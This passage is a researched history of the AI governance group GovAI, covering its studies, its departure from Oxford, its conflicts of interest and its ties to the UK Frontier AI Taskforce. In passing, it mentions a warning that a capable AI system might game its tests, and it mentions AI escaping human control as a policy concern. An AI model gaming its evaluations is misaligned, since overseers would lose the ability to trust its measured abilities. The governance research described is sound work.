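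Three cases from one country are a small base for a general pattern, especially since Leung chose them because they resembled AI. She acknowledged that a model built from history cannot predict exceptions and that AI might be one, for instance if a single company grew rich enough to escape the constraints that had held back earlier companies. Dafoe, who directed the centre where she worked, was one of her two examiners. GovAI lists *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* among its own papers.

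In January 2021, Leung discussed her thesis for more than two hours on a podcast with Matt Clifford, a technology investor who later helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. Clifford mentioned her former post at GovAI when introducing her and called the thesis "superb".

Leung also wrote *AI Policy Levers* (2021) with seven others, including Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Anderljung, Garfinkel and Dafoe. They took up the agenda's question about legal tools and reviewed the powers the US government already had. They described each power's legal basis and past uses, then judged how plausible it was that officials would use it on AI. They ranked ten powers by how likely the government was to use them for openly stated national security reasons.

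| Rank | Power | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal research spending | Steering research by paying for it |
| 2 | Foreign investment restrictions | Blocking foreign purchases of American companies |
| 3 | Export controls | Limiting sales of goods and know-how abroad |
| 4 | Visa vetting | Keeping out foreign researchers whom officials see as a risk |
| 5 | Extended visa pathways | Attracting and keeping foreign talent |
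| 6 | Secrecy orders | Stopping inventors from disclosing what is in a patent application |
| 7 | Prepublication screening | Reviewing research before it appears |
| 8 | Defense Production Act | Directing private industry for national defence |
| 9 | Antitrust enforcement | Restraining or breaking up dominant companies |
| 10 | "Born secret" doctrine | Treating information as classified from the moment of its creation, as with nuclear weapons |

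The report's list of government powers has held up better than its ranking of them. The US government used export controls against China's AI industry the following year, as readers might have expected. But in October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, eighth on the list, to make companies report on the training of their most powerful models. The ranking was based on expert judgement and could not be tested. The report also covered only American law, so British officials could not learn from it what powers their own government had.

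### What the public and AI researchers thought

Dafoe's Sputnik example implied that public opinion could overturn policy quickly, but few people had studied what the public thought about AI. In June 2018 he and Baobao Zhang surveyed American adults, and GovAI published the results in January 2019 (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019). The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 whose mix of age, gender, race and education resembled that of the adult population. GovAI registered its analysis plan in advance, to guard against searching the data for results that looked significant by chance, and made the data and code public.

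In a survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Support was higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with a high school education or less (29%). Respondents were less keen on "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. 31% supported developing it and 27% were opposed. More people expected it to harm humanity than to help, and 12% thought the result would be "extremely bad", possibly human extinction.

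Zhang and Dafoe also asked about trust. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, with about half of respondents having a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in them to develop AI. 41% had that much confidence in technology companies to manage AI, and 26% in the federal government. Facebook ranked last, with more than four in ten respondents having no confidence in it at all.

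The survey found that 82% of Americans agreed that AI or robots "require careful management", which doesn't establish much because few people would argue for careless management. The rankings are more informative. Respondents rated 13 problems by how likely they were to affect many people within ten years and how important it was for governments and companies to manage them. Surveillance, fake and harmful content, cyber attacks and data privacy ranked highest. A failure of AI systems that killed at least a tenth of humanity ranked near the bottom. The Center for the Governance of AI took this to mean that people had discounted the disaster because they thought it unlikely.

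The survey's probability estimates need more caution. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, yet respondents in general ranked harm from AI among the less likely and less serious of 15 global risks. Taken literally, their answers also meant that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade, each affecting at least a tenth of the world's people. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that many respondents had picked answers around the middle of the scale, and called their results "more suggestive than conclusive". *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) presented the findings on trust and the 13 problems to an academic audience.

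Zhang, Anderljung, Dafoe and three others then put similar questions to AI researchers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports answers from 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers trusted international and scientific organisations most and had little trust in national militaries, where they differed most from the American public. A majority strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. About 68% wanted more priority for AI safety research, compared with 49% in a 2016 survey, and 59% thought institutions should review research for possible harms before it is published.

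The researchers' answers mattered because companies and governments compete for their skills, as Leung had argued. But only 17% of those invited took part, and if people who cared about ethics were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate support for safety measures. The survey also dates from 2019, when most AI researchers had never used a system like ChatGPT.

### The failure of the Baruch Plan

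Dafoe's most ambitious kind of international body had a precedent. In March 1946 a group advising the US State Department proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Countries could check that nobody was building bombs because no country would be allowed to do the dangerous work itself. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations, under which no state could veto punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only after controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

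In a journal article after the agenda came out, Dafoe listed the plan among the failures of cooperation worth studying. He and the historian Waqar Zaidi wrote *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which covers 1944 to 1951. They found that radical proposals for international control could win broad support when a technology threatened people's existence. But some of that support was shallow or cynical, and people could back a plan in public while doubting it would ever happen. Secrecy probably did harm by limiting who could debate the options. Scientists had real influence, though they needed political skill to use it. Public opinion sometimes favoured cooperation, but it was poorly informed and open to manipulation. The policymakers of the 1940s seemed to muddle through without a clear grand strategy.

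Zaidi and Dafoe drew their lessons from a single case, which cannot show how often such plans fail or whether a better plan would have succeeded. The most general lessons, such as the advice that experts should be politically savvy, could apply to almost any policy. Dafoe had warned that AI involves different countries, private companies and much broader interests. The companies matter most here. In 1946 the American government owned the bomb, the factories and most of the secrets, and could offer to hand them over, but no government was in that position with AI in 2023.

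### Access to models and chips

Governments cannot recall a model once a developer has published it. Anyone who downloads it can run it privately, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Toby Shevlane, who had already worked with Dafoe on the risks of publishing research, proposed an alternative in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely.

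Under this arrangement, a user sends a request over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. The developer can refuse some requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. Because users never hold the model, they cannot easily study how it works or alter it to get round the restrictions. OpenAI had already offered its language model GPT-3 in roughly this way from 2020. Shevlane treated the practice as a general approach to safety, which moved the argument on from whether developers should publish a model or keep it secret.

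Shevlane's chapter is conceptual and includes no experiment measuring how much misuse structured access prevents. The approach fails if thieves steal the model or another developer publishes an equally capable one. It also leaves the developer to decide who may use the model and for what, and outside researchers may need much deeper access than customers get. He recognised that structured access would need better institutions around it.

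GovAI's work on computing power, or compute, began with the same interest in points of control. Dafoe had included compute among the inputs researchers should measure and asked how a state might close off "assets (like compute)". In 2019 Leung, Fischer and Dafoe wrote an article on export controls for AI. But chips were not yet central to GovAI's thinking about security, as Leung's ratings of microprocessors show.

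Lennart Heim, who had trained as a computer engineer, did much to change that. In 2021, before he joined GovAI, he wrote a series of articles on how compute drives AI progress and why people interested in governance should pay attention to it. He then worked with Jaime Sevilla and others on *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Using data on well-known AI systems, they found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since. That was slower than the three-and-a-half-month doubling time in Dafoe's agenda, but still fast enough that only a few organisations could afford the largest training runs.

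Compute is attractive to regulators because it is physical. People can copy an algorithm or a dataset for almost nothing, but the largest models need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A few companies design and make the most advanced chips, so a government could restrict who gets them. It could also use the amount of compute in a training run as an early sign that a powerful model was coming.

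The measure is crude because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit becomes less meaningful every year. The size of a training run also does not show whether the finished model is dangerous. This work was still new in 2022, and GovAI was as interested in widening access to compute as in restricting it. In April that year, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane proposed that a planned US national resource for AI research offer academics controlled access to existing large models as well as computing time. The proposal combined Shevlane's idea of controlled access with Heim's work on compute.

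### How this matched the problems of 2023

The British government first had to decide which AI risks to worry about, a question GovAI had considered for longer than almost anyone in Whitehall. The summit's two subjects, misuse and loss of control, were both familiar at GovAI and FHI by 2018. But of Dafoe's four catastrophes, the summit's programme covered systems that act against human values and largely left out totalitarian rule, war between great powers and the costs of endless competition. GovAI's survey of the American public would also have supported a different programme, since only one of the four problems that Americans ranked highest, cyber attacks, fell clearly within the summit's scope.

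Preparing an international meeting was closer to what GovAI had practised. Dafoe had written that cooperation often starts with loose norms and moves on to treaties and institutions, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley fits the start of that sequence. Zaidi and Dafoe gave reasons to be wary of grand proposals that governments could praise without meaning to adopt. An official who had read both works would have known what had gone wrong before, though not which countries to invite or what to put in the communiqué.

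The Taskforce also had to examine models that belonged to private companies. In June 2023 Sunak announced that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain early or priority access for research and safety purposes. Shevlane had helped with part of this problem by explaining how outsiders could use a model without possessing it, but he was mainly concerned with protecting the world from a model's users. A government examiner needs more freedom than an ordinary user, including access before release and perhaps permission to test the model without its safeguards.

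Leung had described the wider weakness behind this problem, governments' dependence on companies for knowledge of the technology. DSIT, with its single frontier AI researcher, was an extreme case. The Taskforce later recommended her thesis to people interested in its work. But she had written about how the balance of power between states and companies shifts, and a new head of a government team would not have learned from her how to recruit machine-learning engineers on civil service pay.

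GovAI had paid far less attention to Britain. The public survey, Leung's case studies and the review of legal powers were all about the United States, and the Baruch Plan was an American proposal. This focus was reasonable in 2018, when the leading companies were American or Chinese, but it left open what Britain could do by itself when its one leading laboratory, DeepMind, had an American owner. None of the six studies had examined the approach Britain took in 2023, which was to host a summit and build up expertise without asking Parliament for new powers over AI companies.

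The widest gap was in hands-on testing. The Taskforce needed people who could write tests, run them and interpret the results. Dafoe had asked for better measures of AI abilities and had warned that a capable system might game its tests. But the six studies were two surveys, a set of historical case studies, a history of one diplomatic failure, a legal review and a conceptual chapter, and none included an experiment on an AI model. GovAI researchers co-wrote papers on the policy side of testing in 2023, while the Taskforce looked for the practical skills in companies, universities and technical non-profits such as ARC Evals.

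## Leaving Oxford and turning to policy work, 2021 to 2022

In June 2021 GovAI announced that it was leaving the University of Oxford to become an independent non-profit. The immediate cause was that DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had offered Allan Dafoe a senior role. According to GovAI, the university would not let him combine it with his Oxford post. GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre if he took the job without keeping that post.

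GovAI also gave other reasons. It had already thought about setting up a non-profit for "longtermist" AI governance researchers, who give great weight to AI's effects on future generations. A non-profit would have much less administration and could take on new kinds of work. By then, most of the people GovAI counted as members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

Sandberg blamed the departure on the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions and did not mention DeepMind. DeepMind's offer probably explains why GovAI left in 2021, and the restrictions probably explain why it left instead of looking for another Oxford academic to lead it. In January 2022, Garfinkel listed more flexibility in hiring and fundraising first among the benefits of leaving. The faculty had frozen both in 2020.

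### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough described what went wrong between FHI and Oxford. The many former FHI staff he interviewed all believed that the freeze and other measures were meant to throttle the institute. The university sent him only the brief statement it had issued when FHI closed, and the faculty's chair declined to comment. The article includes criticism of FHI, mostly from people who had worked there.

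By Ough's account, FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty judged work by papers in prestigious journals, which FHI cared about less and less. The faculty also had small grievances. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, travelled without filling in risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, which left the faculty to pay the bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

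FHI made things worse by asking its main funder, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. In August 2021, two months after GovAI announced its departure, Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from FHI. In his letter he praised Nick Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty against Cotton-Barratt's wishes, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

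In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the Future of Humanity Institute's remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, blaming "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. A month later, GovAI had 25 people. If Oxford had agreed to the dual appointment, GovAI might have entered 2023 as part of an institute that could not hire, and it would have had fewer people to lend to the government or to write for it.

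### A non-profit without a legal existence

GovAI announced its relaunch on 29 October 2021, according to the EA Forum. Garfinkel led it as acting director, and Dafoe became its president. The break with Oxford was only partial. According to GovAI, Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and the head of FHI's AI governance team. GovAI also kept its offices in the same building as FHI.

Eight people worked under them. Markus Anderljung, who had joined as a project manager in 2018, became head of policy. Others worked on surveys, the economics of AI, mathematical models of strategy, and operations. Toby Shevlane was about to join as a research fellow. GovAI listed another 18 people as affiliates, including Jade Leung and a German lawyer, Jonas Schuett.

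When GovAI left the university, it was not yet a legal entity. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building, became its fiscal sponsor and took over Oxford's role. GovAI called the arrangement temporary, but it lasted until 2024, when GovAI set up its own legal entities. In the meantime, the charity changed its name to Effective Ventures, which is why that name appears in GovAI's later documents.

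Under this arrangement, the charity's trustees had formal authority over GovAI. GovAI also had an advisory board and promised to follow its recommendations, though they were not binding. It planned for the advisers to become its trustees once it was legally independent. Garfinkel made the final decisions inside GovAI, except for those that the trustees or advisers ought to make.

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021, according to its annual report, more than twice the total of the earlier grants made specifically to Dafoe and his team. In December 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $2,537,600 for two years of research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. If GovAI counted all of it in the 2021 total, one funder supplied two-thirds of the money. By July 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had given more than $600,000,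 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. That would leave roughly half a million dollars from GovAI's two other main donors, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous donor.

This money was easier to use than FHI's had been, since the faculty could no longer freeze GovAI's hiring. When it relaunched, GovAI was recruiting for two posts, including a chief of staff who would take over many of the duties the director still handled.

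### A DeepMind employee and a group that studies regulation

GovAI had said in June that Dafoe would continue to co-lead it after he joined DeepMind. An EA Forum commenter using the name ofer called this a severe conflict of interest. New rules for AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price, and GovAI studied such rules. The commenter quoted questions from Dafoe's own research agenda about when the state should step in and what legal tools it could use to control AI companies, and asked how having a DeepMind employee in charge would influence that work.

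The commenter was concerned about what GovAI might avoid doing as well as what it did. Avoidance is harder to detect. Outsiders can criticise a biased paper, but they cannot see one that nobody wrote because it would have been awkward for the boss's other employer.

The commenter had also claimed that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximise its share price, but later withdrew the claim, calling it somewhere between inaccurate and wrong. The objection does not depend on that claim, because Dafoe's salary and career at DeepMind would have given him a reason to avoid harming the company whatever its legal duties were.

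GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It said that most of its work so far had been "fairly foundational" and had seldom judged whether there should be more regulation or less. This was accurate but not very reassuring, since a company that wants to avoid regulation has little to fear from researchers who do not call for it. GovAI also said that its research was becoming more useful to policymakers, so this defence was already weakening.

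It then listed the safeguards it expected to adopt. Industry, policy and academia would each have less than a majority of the board, and Dafoe would have a co-leader. Anyone with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the decision concerned, for example if GovAI published a ranking of how responsible the various AI companies were. Conflicts are much less obvious in decisions such as what to study next year.

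By the relaunch in October, GovAI no longer described Dafoe as a co-leader. As president he advised the organisation and worked on research projects, while Garfinkel ran it. This change dealt with the most direct part of the problem, though GovAI did not say whether it was related to the objection. But Dafoe still chaired the advisory board, whose members were due to become GovAI's trustees.

GovAI wrote a conflict-of-interest policy when it relaunched. In the version from its years under Effective Ventures, GovAI acknowledges that roles like Dafoe's need careful attention, and asks staff and affiliates to withdraw from any decision in which they have a moderate or strong conflict. If the conflict is strong, it also asks them not to offer opinions or anything else that could bias the decision. The policy does not explain what separates a moderate conflict from a strong one, or who decides.

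GovAI's rules on money were firmer but also incomplete. It did not accept donations from for-profit organisations, and it promised to refuse any gift it believed might compromise its independence. The commenter welcomed this but pointed out two gaps. First, GovAI said only that it did not "currently" take company money, and a researcher who hopes for a company grant later may be careful now. Second, the people who wanted a gift would also decide whether it was compromising. The commenter suggested that GovAI accept money from outside effective altruism only if every board member agreed. This would have guarded against industry influence but made GovAI even more dependent on one movement.

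The same commenter asked about a donor named in the 2021 annual report. GovAI then removed the name, explaining that the donor had wanted to stay anonymous. It described the donor only as a non-profit with funding from outside the AI industry, a claim readers could not check.

GovAI had ties to OpenAI as well as DeepMind. Dafoe was one of its five advisers, and two others, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The other two were Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI. GovAI could still say that industry had no majority, because neither Toner nor McCauley worked for OpenAI and its board ran a non-profit. But three of the five advisers had formal responsibilities at either DeepMind or OpenAI, the two companies then leading the field.

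Some of GovAI's donors had stakes in AI as well. Tallinn led the first large investment in the AI company Anthropic in May 2021. The Center for Emerging Risk Research and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, took part. GovAI's ban on corporate donations did not cover donors who invested in AI companies. These investors said they were backing Anthropic because they cared about safety, and it would be surprising if they had funded GovAI to protect their shares. But GovAI was less independent of AI companies than its policy might suggest.

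It is hard to tell whether any of this affected GovAI's work. In 2023 several GovAI researchers helped write "Frontier AI Regulation", which called for government standards and discussed licences for the most advanced models. Such rules would have restricted DeepMind, which is evidence against the fear that GovAI would go easy on Dafoe's employer. But large companies can meet licensing requirements more easily than small rivals, so the rules could also have helped DeepMind.

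### Training people and forming a policy team

GovAI planned to use its new freedom to train more people and get closer to policymakers. It trained people mainly through fellowships. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022), some of that summer's fellows were new to their subject, while others were extending earlier research. Emma Bluemke, who ran the programme for about two years, expanded it from a cohort of four with very little structure to a much larger one with supervision, question-and-answer sessions and career advice.

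GovAI also took on its first Research Scholars in this period. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), one member of the first cohort went on to lead a team at Demos, a British think tank. Another headed a major programme at RAND, an American research organisation, and a third founded a group that arranges talks between American and Chinese researchers.

GovAI presents Lennart Heim as the best example of its training's success. He arrived as a winter fellow "with limited experience", became a Research Scholar and then joined the staff. Within two years policymakers were regularly asking for his advice on computing power. It is hard to measure how much the fellowship contributed, because Heim had already written a series of articles on computing power and GovAI chose him from many applicants. He might have become an expert without GovAI, though probably more slowly and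 with fewer contacts.

The policy work became more organised on 1 August 2022, when Anderljung, in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, introduced a group of three: himself, Heim and Schuett. He thought the field lacked rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. The team would start with three subjects:

- Computing power, and whether governments could use it to monitor AI development or restrict access to dangerous abilities.
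- The way AI companies run themselves, including how boards oversee managers and what companies could learn from risk management in other industries.
- Regulation, including the question "Should foundation models be a regulatory target?"

The third subject was well timed, because British ministers first mentioned a taskforce on foundation models seven months later. Anderljung was writing before the release of ChatGPT, when few officials anywhere were asking whether to regulate the models themselves rather than particular uses of them.

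He also explained that the team would start some projects from a desirable outcome, such as an effective treaty on AI, and reason backwards to the steps that would make it more likely. It would start others from an event, such as a huge American government investment in AI, and work out what to do beforehand. One of his goals was to examine how outside experts could scrutinise the most powerful models without helping those models' abilities to spread. The British government gave its own researchers a very similar task in 2023.

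GovAI said the team would spend some time advising and advocating but expected to "lean heavily on other actors for that". The team intended its work for the American, British and European governments and for AI companies. Anderljung lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to most of the companies.

In an interview published that year, *Markus Anderljung on the AI Policy Landscape*, he recommended influencing AI companies by finding a problem they already had or would soon have. If GovAI's researchers took the same approach with governments, their advice would have been about ordinary current problems even when their motives concerned the distant future. That would be a sensible way to be heard, but it would leave few distinctive traces of GovAI in the policies that followed.

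### Contact with Whitehall

GovAI's best-documented contribution to British policy in 2021 was to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, a report on preparing the country for extreme risks that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in June. Ord, Leung and Anderljung were among the six people who wrote the chapter. GovAI's annual report for 2021 summarised the work GovAI had led and only listed the work to which its people had contributed, including *Future Proof*. No other publication in the annual report dealt with British policy.

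Sandberg says that the paymaster general, a Cabinet Office minister, mentioned *Future Proof* favourably in a speech. But the report also covered biological threats and government risk management in general, and Sandberg does not say which part the minister praised. In September the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, at the United Nations General Assembly. Ord soon appeared on GovAI's list of advisers, but he had written the book as a philosopher at FHI. These were successes for the wider group of people around FHI, and GovAI's share in them was small.

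Also in September 2021, the government published its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan concerned mostly with investment, skills and getting more businesses to use AI. In one passage, ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that could do most things people can but did not share human aims. They asked the Office for AI, a small government unit, to coordinate an assessment of long-term safety and risks. British policy had therefore raised the idea that AI might escape human control, if only briefly, nearly two years before Sunak announced a summit on it.

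GovAI did not claim any part in the strategy, although it came out three months after *Future Proof* and covered one of GovAI's main subjects. In the annual report he published less than four months later, Garfinkel drew particular attention to a paper on cooperation between AI systems, because it had led to a $15 million foundation, but he did not mention the strategy. As a director thanking his funders and recruiting staff, he would have had good reason to mention it if GovAI had shaped the wording. The worry it expressed was also familiar to many others in touch with officials, including researchers at Cambridge, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and DeepMind.

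GovAI took a closer interest in the 2021 strategy in January 2024, when it held a roundtable with Demos on British AI strategy. Seger (2024) compiled the background reading, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*, which has a section on the 2021 strategy.

As far as GovAI's own accounts show, its people first worked inside the British government in the spring of 2022. Anderljung and Schuett spent a few months on loan to the Brexit Opportunities Unit, a Cabinet Office team that looked for rules Britain could change after leaving the European Union. According to his GovAI staff profile, Anderljung was a senior AI policy specialist and advised on the country's approach to regulating AI. Schuett's title is not public. Sandberg may have been thinking partly of Anderljung, who had worked at FHI until the split, when he wrote that several junior FHI researchers had gone on secondment to government.

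They came at a useful time, as the government was deciding how to regulate AI. In September 2021 the Office for AI had promised a white paper on the subject early the next year, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies data and AI. The government missed that deadline. In July 2022, shortly after the loan, it published a shorter policy paper proposing to leave regulation to existing bodies, such as those that oversee medicines or finance, instead of creating a central AI regulator. The white paper, published on 29 March 2023, described its approach as "proportionate and pro-innovation" (quoted in Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*).

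So two GovAI researchers were working on AI regulation in the Cabinet Office while the government was deciding how to regulate AI. This is much firmer evidence of contact between GovAI and British officials than anything known from before 2021, but it does not show what the researchers changed. Neither GovAI nor the government has published the advice they gave, and none of the officials they worked for has described it in public. It is also unclear whether GovAI or the Cabinet Office paid them.

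The July paper suggests their influence was limited. In it, the government proposed to regulate AI according to how people use it, which is nearly the opposite of regulating the most powerful models as such. Two weeks later Anderljung listed the regulation of foundation models as a question his new team would study. If he or Schuett had pressed officials to single out those models, they had not succeeded. They may have influenced details in ways that are hard to trace, or only helped with work whose direction ministers had already chosen. Ministers had set up the unit to find ways of loosening regulation, which made it a difficult place to argue for more.

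Apart from the July paper, the loan probably also helped GovAI by teaching Anderljung and Schuett how the government was approaching AI and letting officials get to know them. This may have made it easier for GovAI to lend staff to DSIT in 2023, although GovAI has not said so.

GovAI's advice on computing power is easier to judge, because both the advice and the result are public. In 2022 GovAI submitted evidence to the Future of Compute Review that emphasised the risks. When the review came out in March 2023, GovAI welcomed it but called it a "significant missed opportunity", because it did not address how to ensure people used the computing power responsibly. Jess Whittlestone was the lead author of that response. She had also written the AI chapter of *Future Proof* with Anderljung, Leung and Ord.

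## GovAI people in and around the Frontier AI Taskforce

No public record shows that anyone who set up the Frontier AI Taskforce had worked for GovAI. Jade Leung, who had worked there, joined the Taskforce in October 2023, about four months after it began. GovAI also lent staff to DSIT, the Taskforce's parent department, but did not name them in its annual report, and government records identify only some of them.

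### How the team came together

In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that, after discussing economic opportunities, he surprised them by asking about the risks and why they had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also got all three to agree to give his government access to new models before release. TIME's sources may have conflated two events, because the statement came out about a week after the meeting. In this account, the push came from Sunak and the companies' warnings. TIME does not mention GovAI, though a 2025 retrospective could easily leave out a non-profit that had written memos.

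A small team in Downing Street then had to work out what the agreement meant. The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials soon found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking for the weights had been a mistake. They ended up with something close to the structured access that GovAI's Toby Shevlane had proposed, in which the developer keeps the model. Someone who knew GovAI's work well might have started with that proposal, which hints that GovAI was not guiding the negotiations. The hint is weak, because government testers had good reasons to want more access than an ordinary user gets.

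Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce on 12 June, six days before the government announced his appointment. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the investment fund Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written an annual report on the state of AI. He reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, the official register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists no post at GovAI or other link to it.

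Ollie Ilott, the director, led the civil servants on the team. He came from Downing Street, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Before that, he had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team and worked on Brexit. Nothing in this background suggests a link to GovAI.

Donelan had recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar, who became her adviser and was the department's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. Hogarth later recalled that he and Rajkumar began hiring for the Taskforce in July 2023. The two probably did the most to shape the early team, and neither has a known GovAI background.

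The Frontier AI Taskforce said that some of its early recruits had experience at large technology companies, including DeepMind and Microsoft, and that others came from AI safety research groups. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI research, which rose from three in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. A political scientist or lawyer from GovAI would have added little to that total.

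Yarin Gal joined as research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, where he led a machine learning group. His Oxford post does not connect him with GovAI, which left the university in 2021 and was never part of his group. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, helped plan the research programme before the summit. He returned to academia and advocacy after six months.

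The Taskforce also had an advisory board, initially with seven members. Three worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, an investor and the prime minister's joint representative for the summit. None of the seven appears in GovAI's 2024 staff list or its current list of affiliates.

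| Person | Part in the Taskforce | Came from | Known tie to GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investment | None |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Downing Street | None |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Helped hire the first researchers | A PhD, then DSIT | None |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | University of Oxford | None |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research | University of Cambridge | Some of the same funders |
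| Rumman Chowdhury | Work on social harms | Humane Intelligence | None |
| Jade Leung | Joined in October 2023 | OpenAI | Former head of research and partnerships |
| Divya Siddarth | Secondee working on social tests | Collective Intelligence Project | Co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation" |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Entrepreneur First | A relative was a GovAI research scholar |
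| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Université de Montréal | Cited "Frontier AI Regulation" |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Alignment Research Center | Once advised GovAI's largest funder |

### Jade Leung

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it had recruited Leung on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. At OpenAI she had led the company's work on governing very advanced AI, including regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for future models. Hogarth welcomed her and recommended her doctoral thesis, which he said was about "approaching the hardest problems in AI governance".

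Leung's thesis dates from her years with Dafoe's team at Oxford, so the chair of the Taskforce had publicly recommended a piece of GovAI research. His recommendation shows more about what the Taskforce team read than any other document does. However, he didn't say that the thesis came from GovAI, and he introduced Leung only as someone from OpenAI. None of the three progress reports he wrote between September 2023 and February 2024 mentions GovAI.

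Her time at OpenAI might explain the appointment just as well. She had spent almost three years as GovAI's head of research and partnerships before moving to OpenAI in 2021, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to prime minister* (2025). She joined OpenAI as a governance and policy adviser and rose to lead its governance team. Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce's hardest problem was persuading leading AI researchers to join a government that could not match their pay. Someone who had just left a senior job at the best-known AI company would have been a rare recruit even without a GovAI background.

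Clifford had also known her work since at least 2021, when he interviewed her about the thesis. When the prime minister appointed her as his AI adviser in 2025, Clifford called it "a superb appointment". No public account identifies who suggested her for the Taskforce, but the team could have found her without GovAI's help.

On the other hand, GovAI probably shaped what she brought with her. She had studied how governments and companies compete for control of a technology before she worked at an AI company, and she kept working with her old colleagues afterwards. While at OpenAI, she co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation" with Markus Anderljung and others from GovAI, three months before she joined the government. GovAI's *Team* page still lists her as an affiliate, next to her government titles, so the connection outlasted her move. The page has no description of the role, which in her case may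 be little more than a courtesy.

Her influence on the Taskforce itself was probably small, because she had so little time there. By the day of the announcement, the team already had a chair, a director, partners and a programme of demonstrations for the summit, and Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute four days earlier. She may have advised officials while she was still at OpenAI, but nothing published shows it.

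TIME reported in a profile that she took a large pay cut to join because she believed a body representing the public, rather than the companies that develop AI, should decide how to govern it. Her reason fits the argument of her thesis, but it was also the Taskforce's official purpose before she arrived. Hogarth had argued in September that without neutral testers, AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

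Hogarth, whom Leung worked for, wrote in February 2024 that she had "already created enormous value" at the institute. The praise is vague and covers the months after the summit. Leung became the institute's chief technology officer and is now its vice-chair, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page.

### The staff GovAI lent

GovAI said that it supported the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) through "secondments" in 2023. A government document supports part of this claim by recording one secondment. In *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published on 10 October 2024, DSIT states that a member of Clifford's family was a research scholar at GovAI and had recently completed a secondment to the department.

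The register shows that GovAI lent DSIT at least one person, but it doesn't include the person's name, team or dates. DSIT published the register almost a year after the summit and last updated it in February 2025, so "recently" may refer to a secondment in 2023, 2024 or both.

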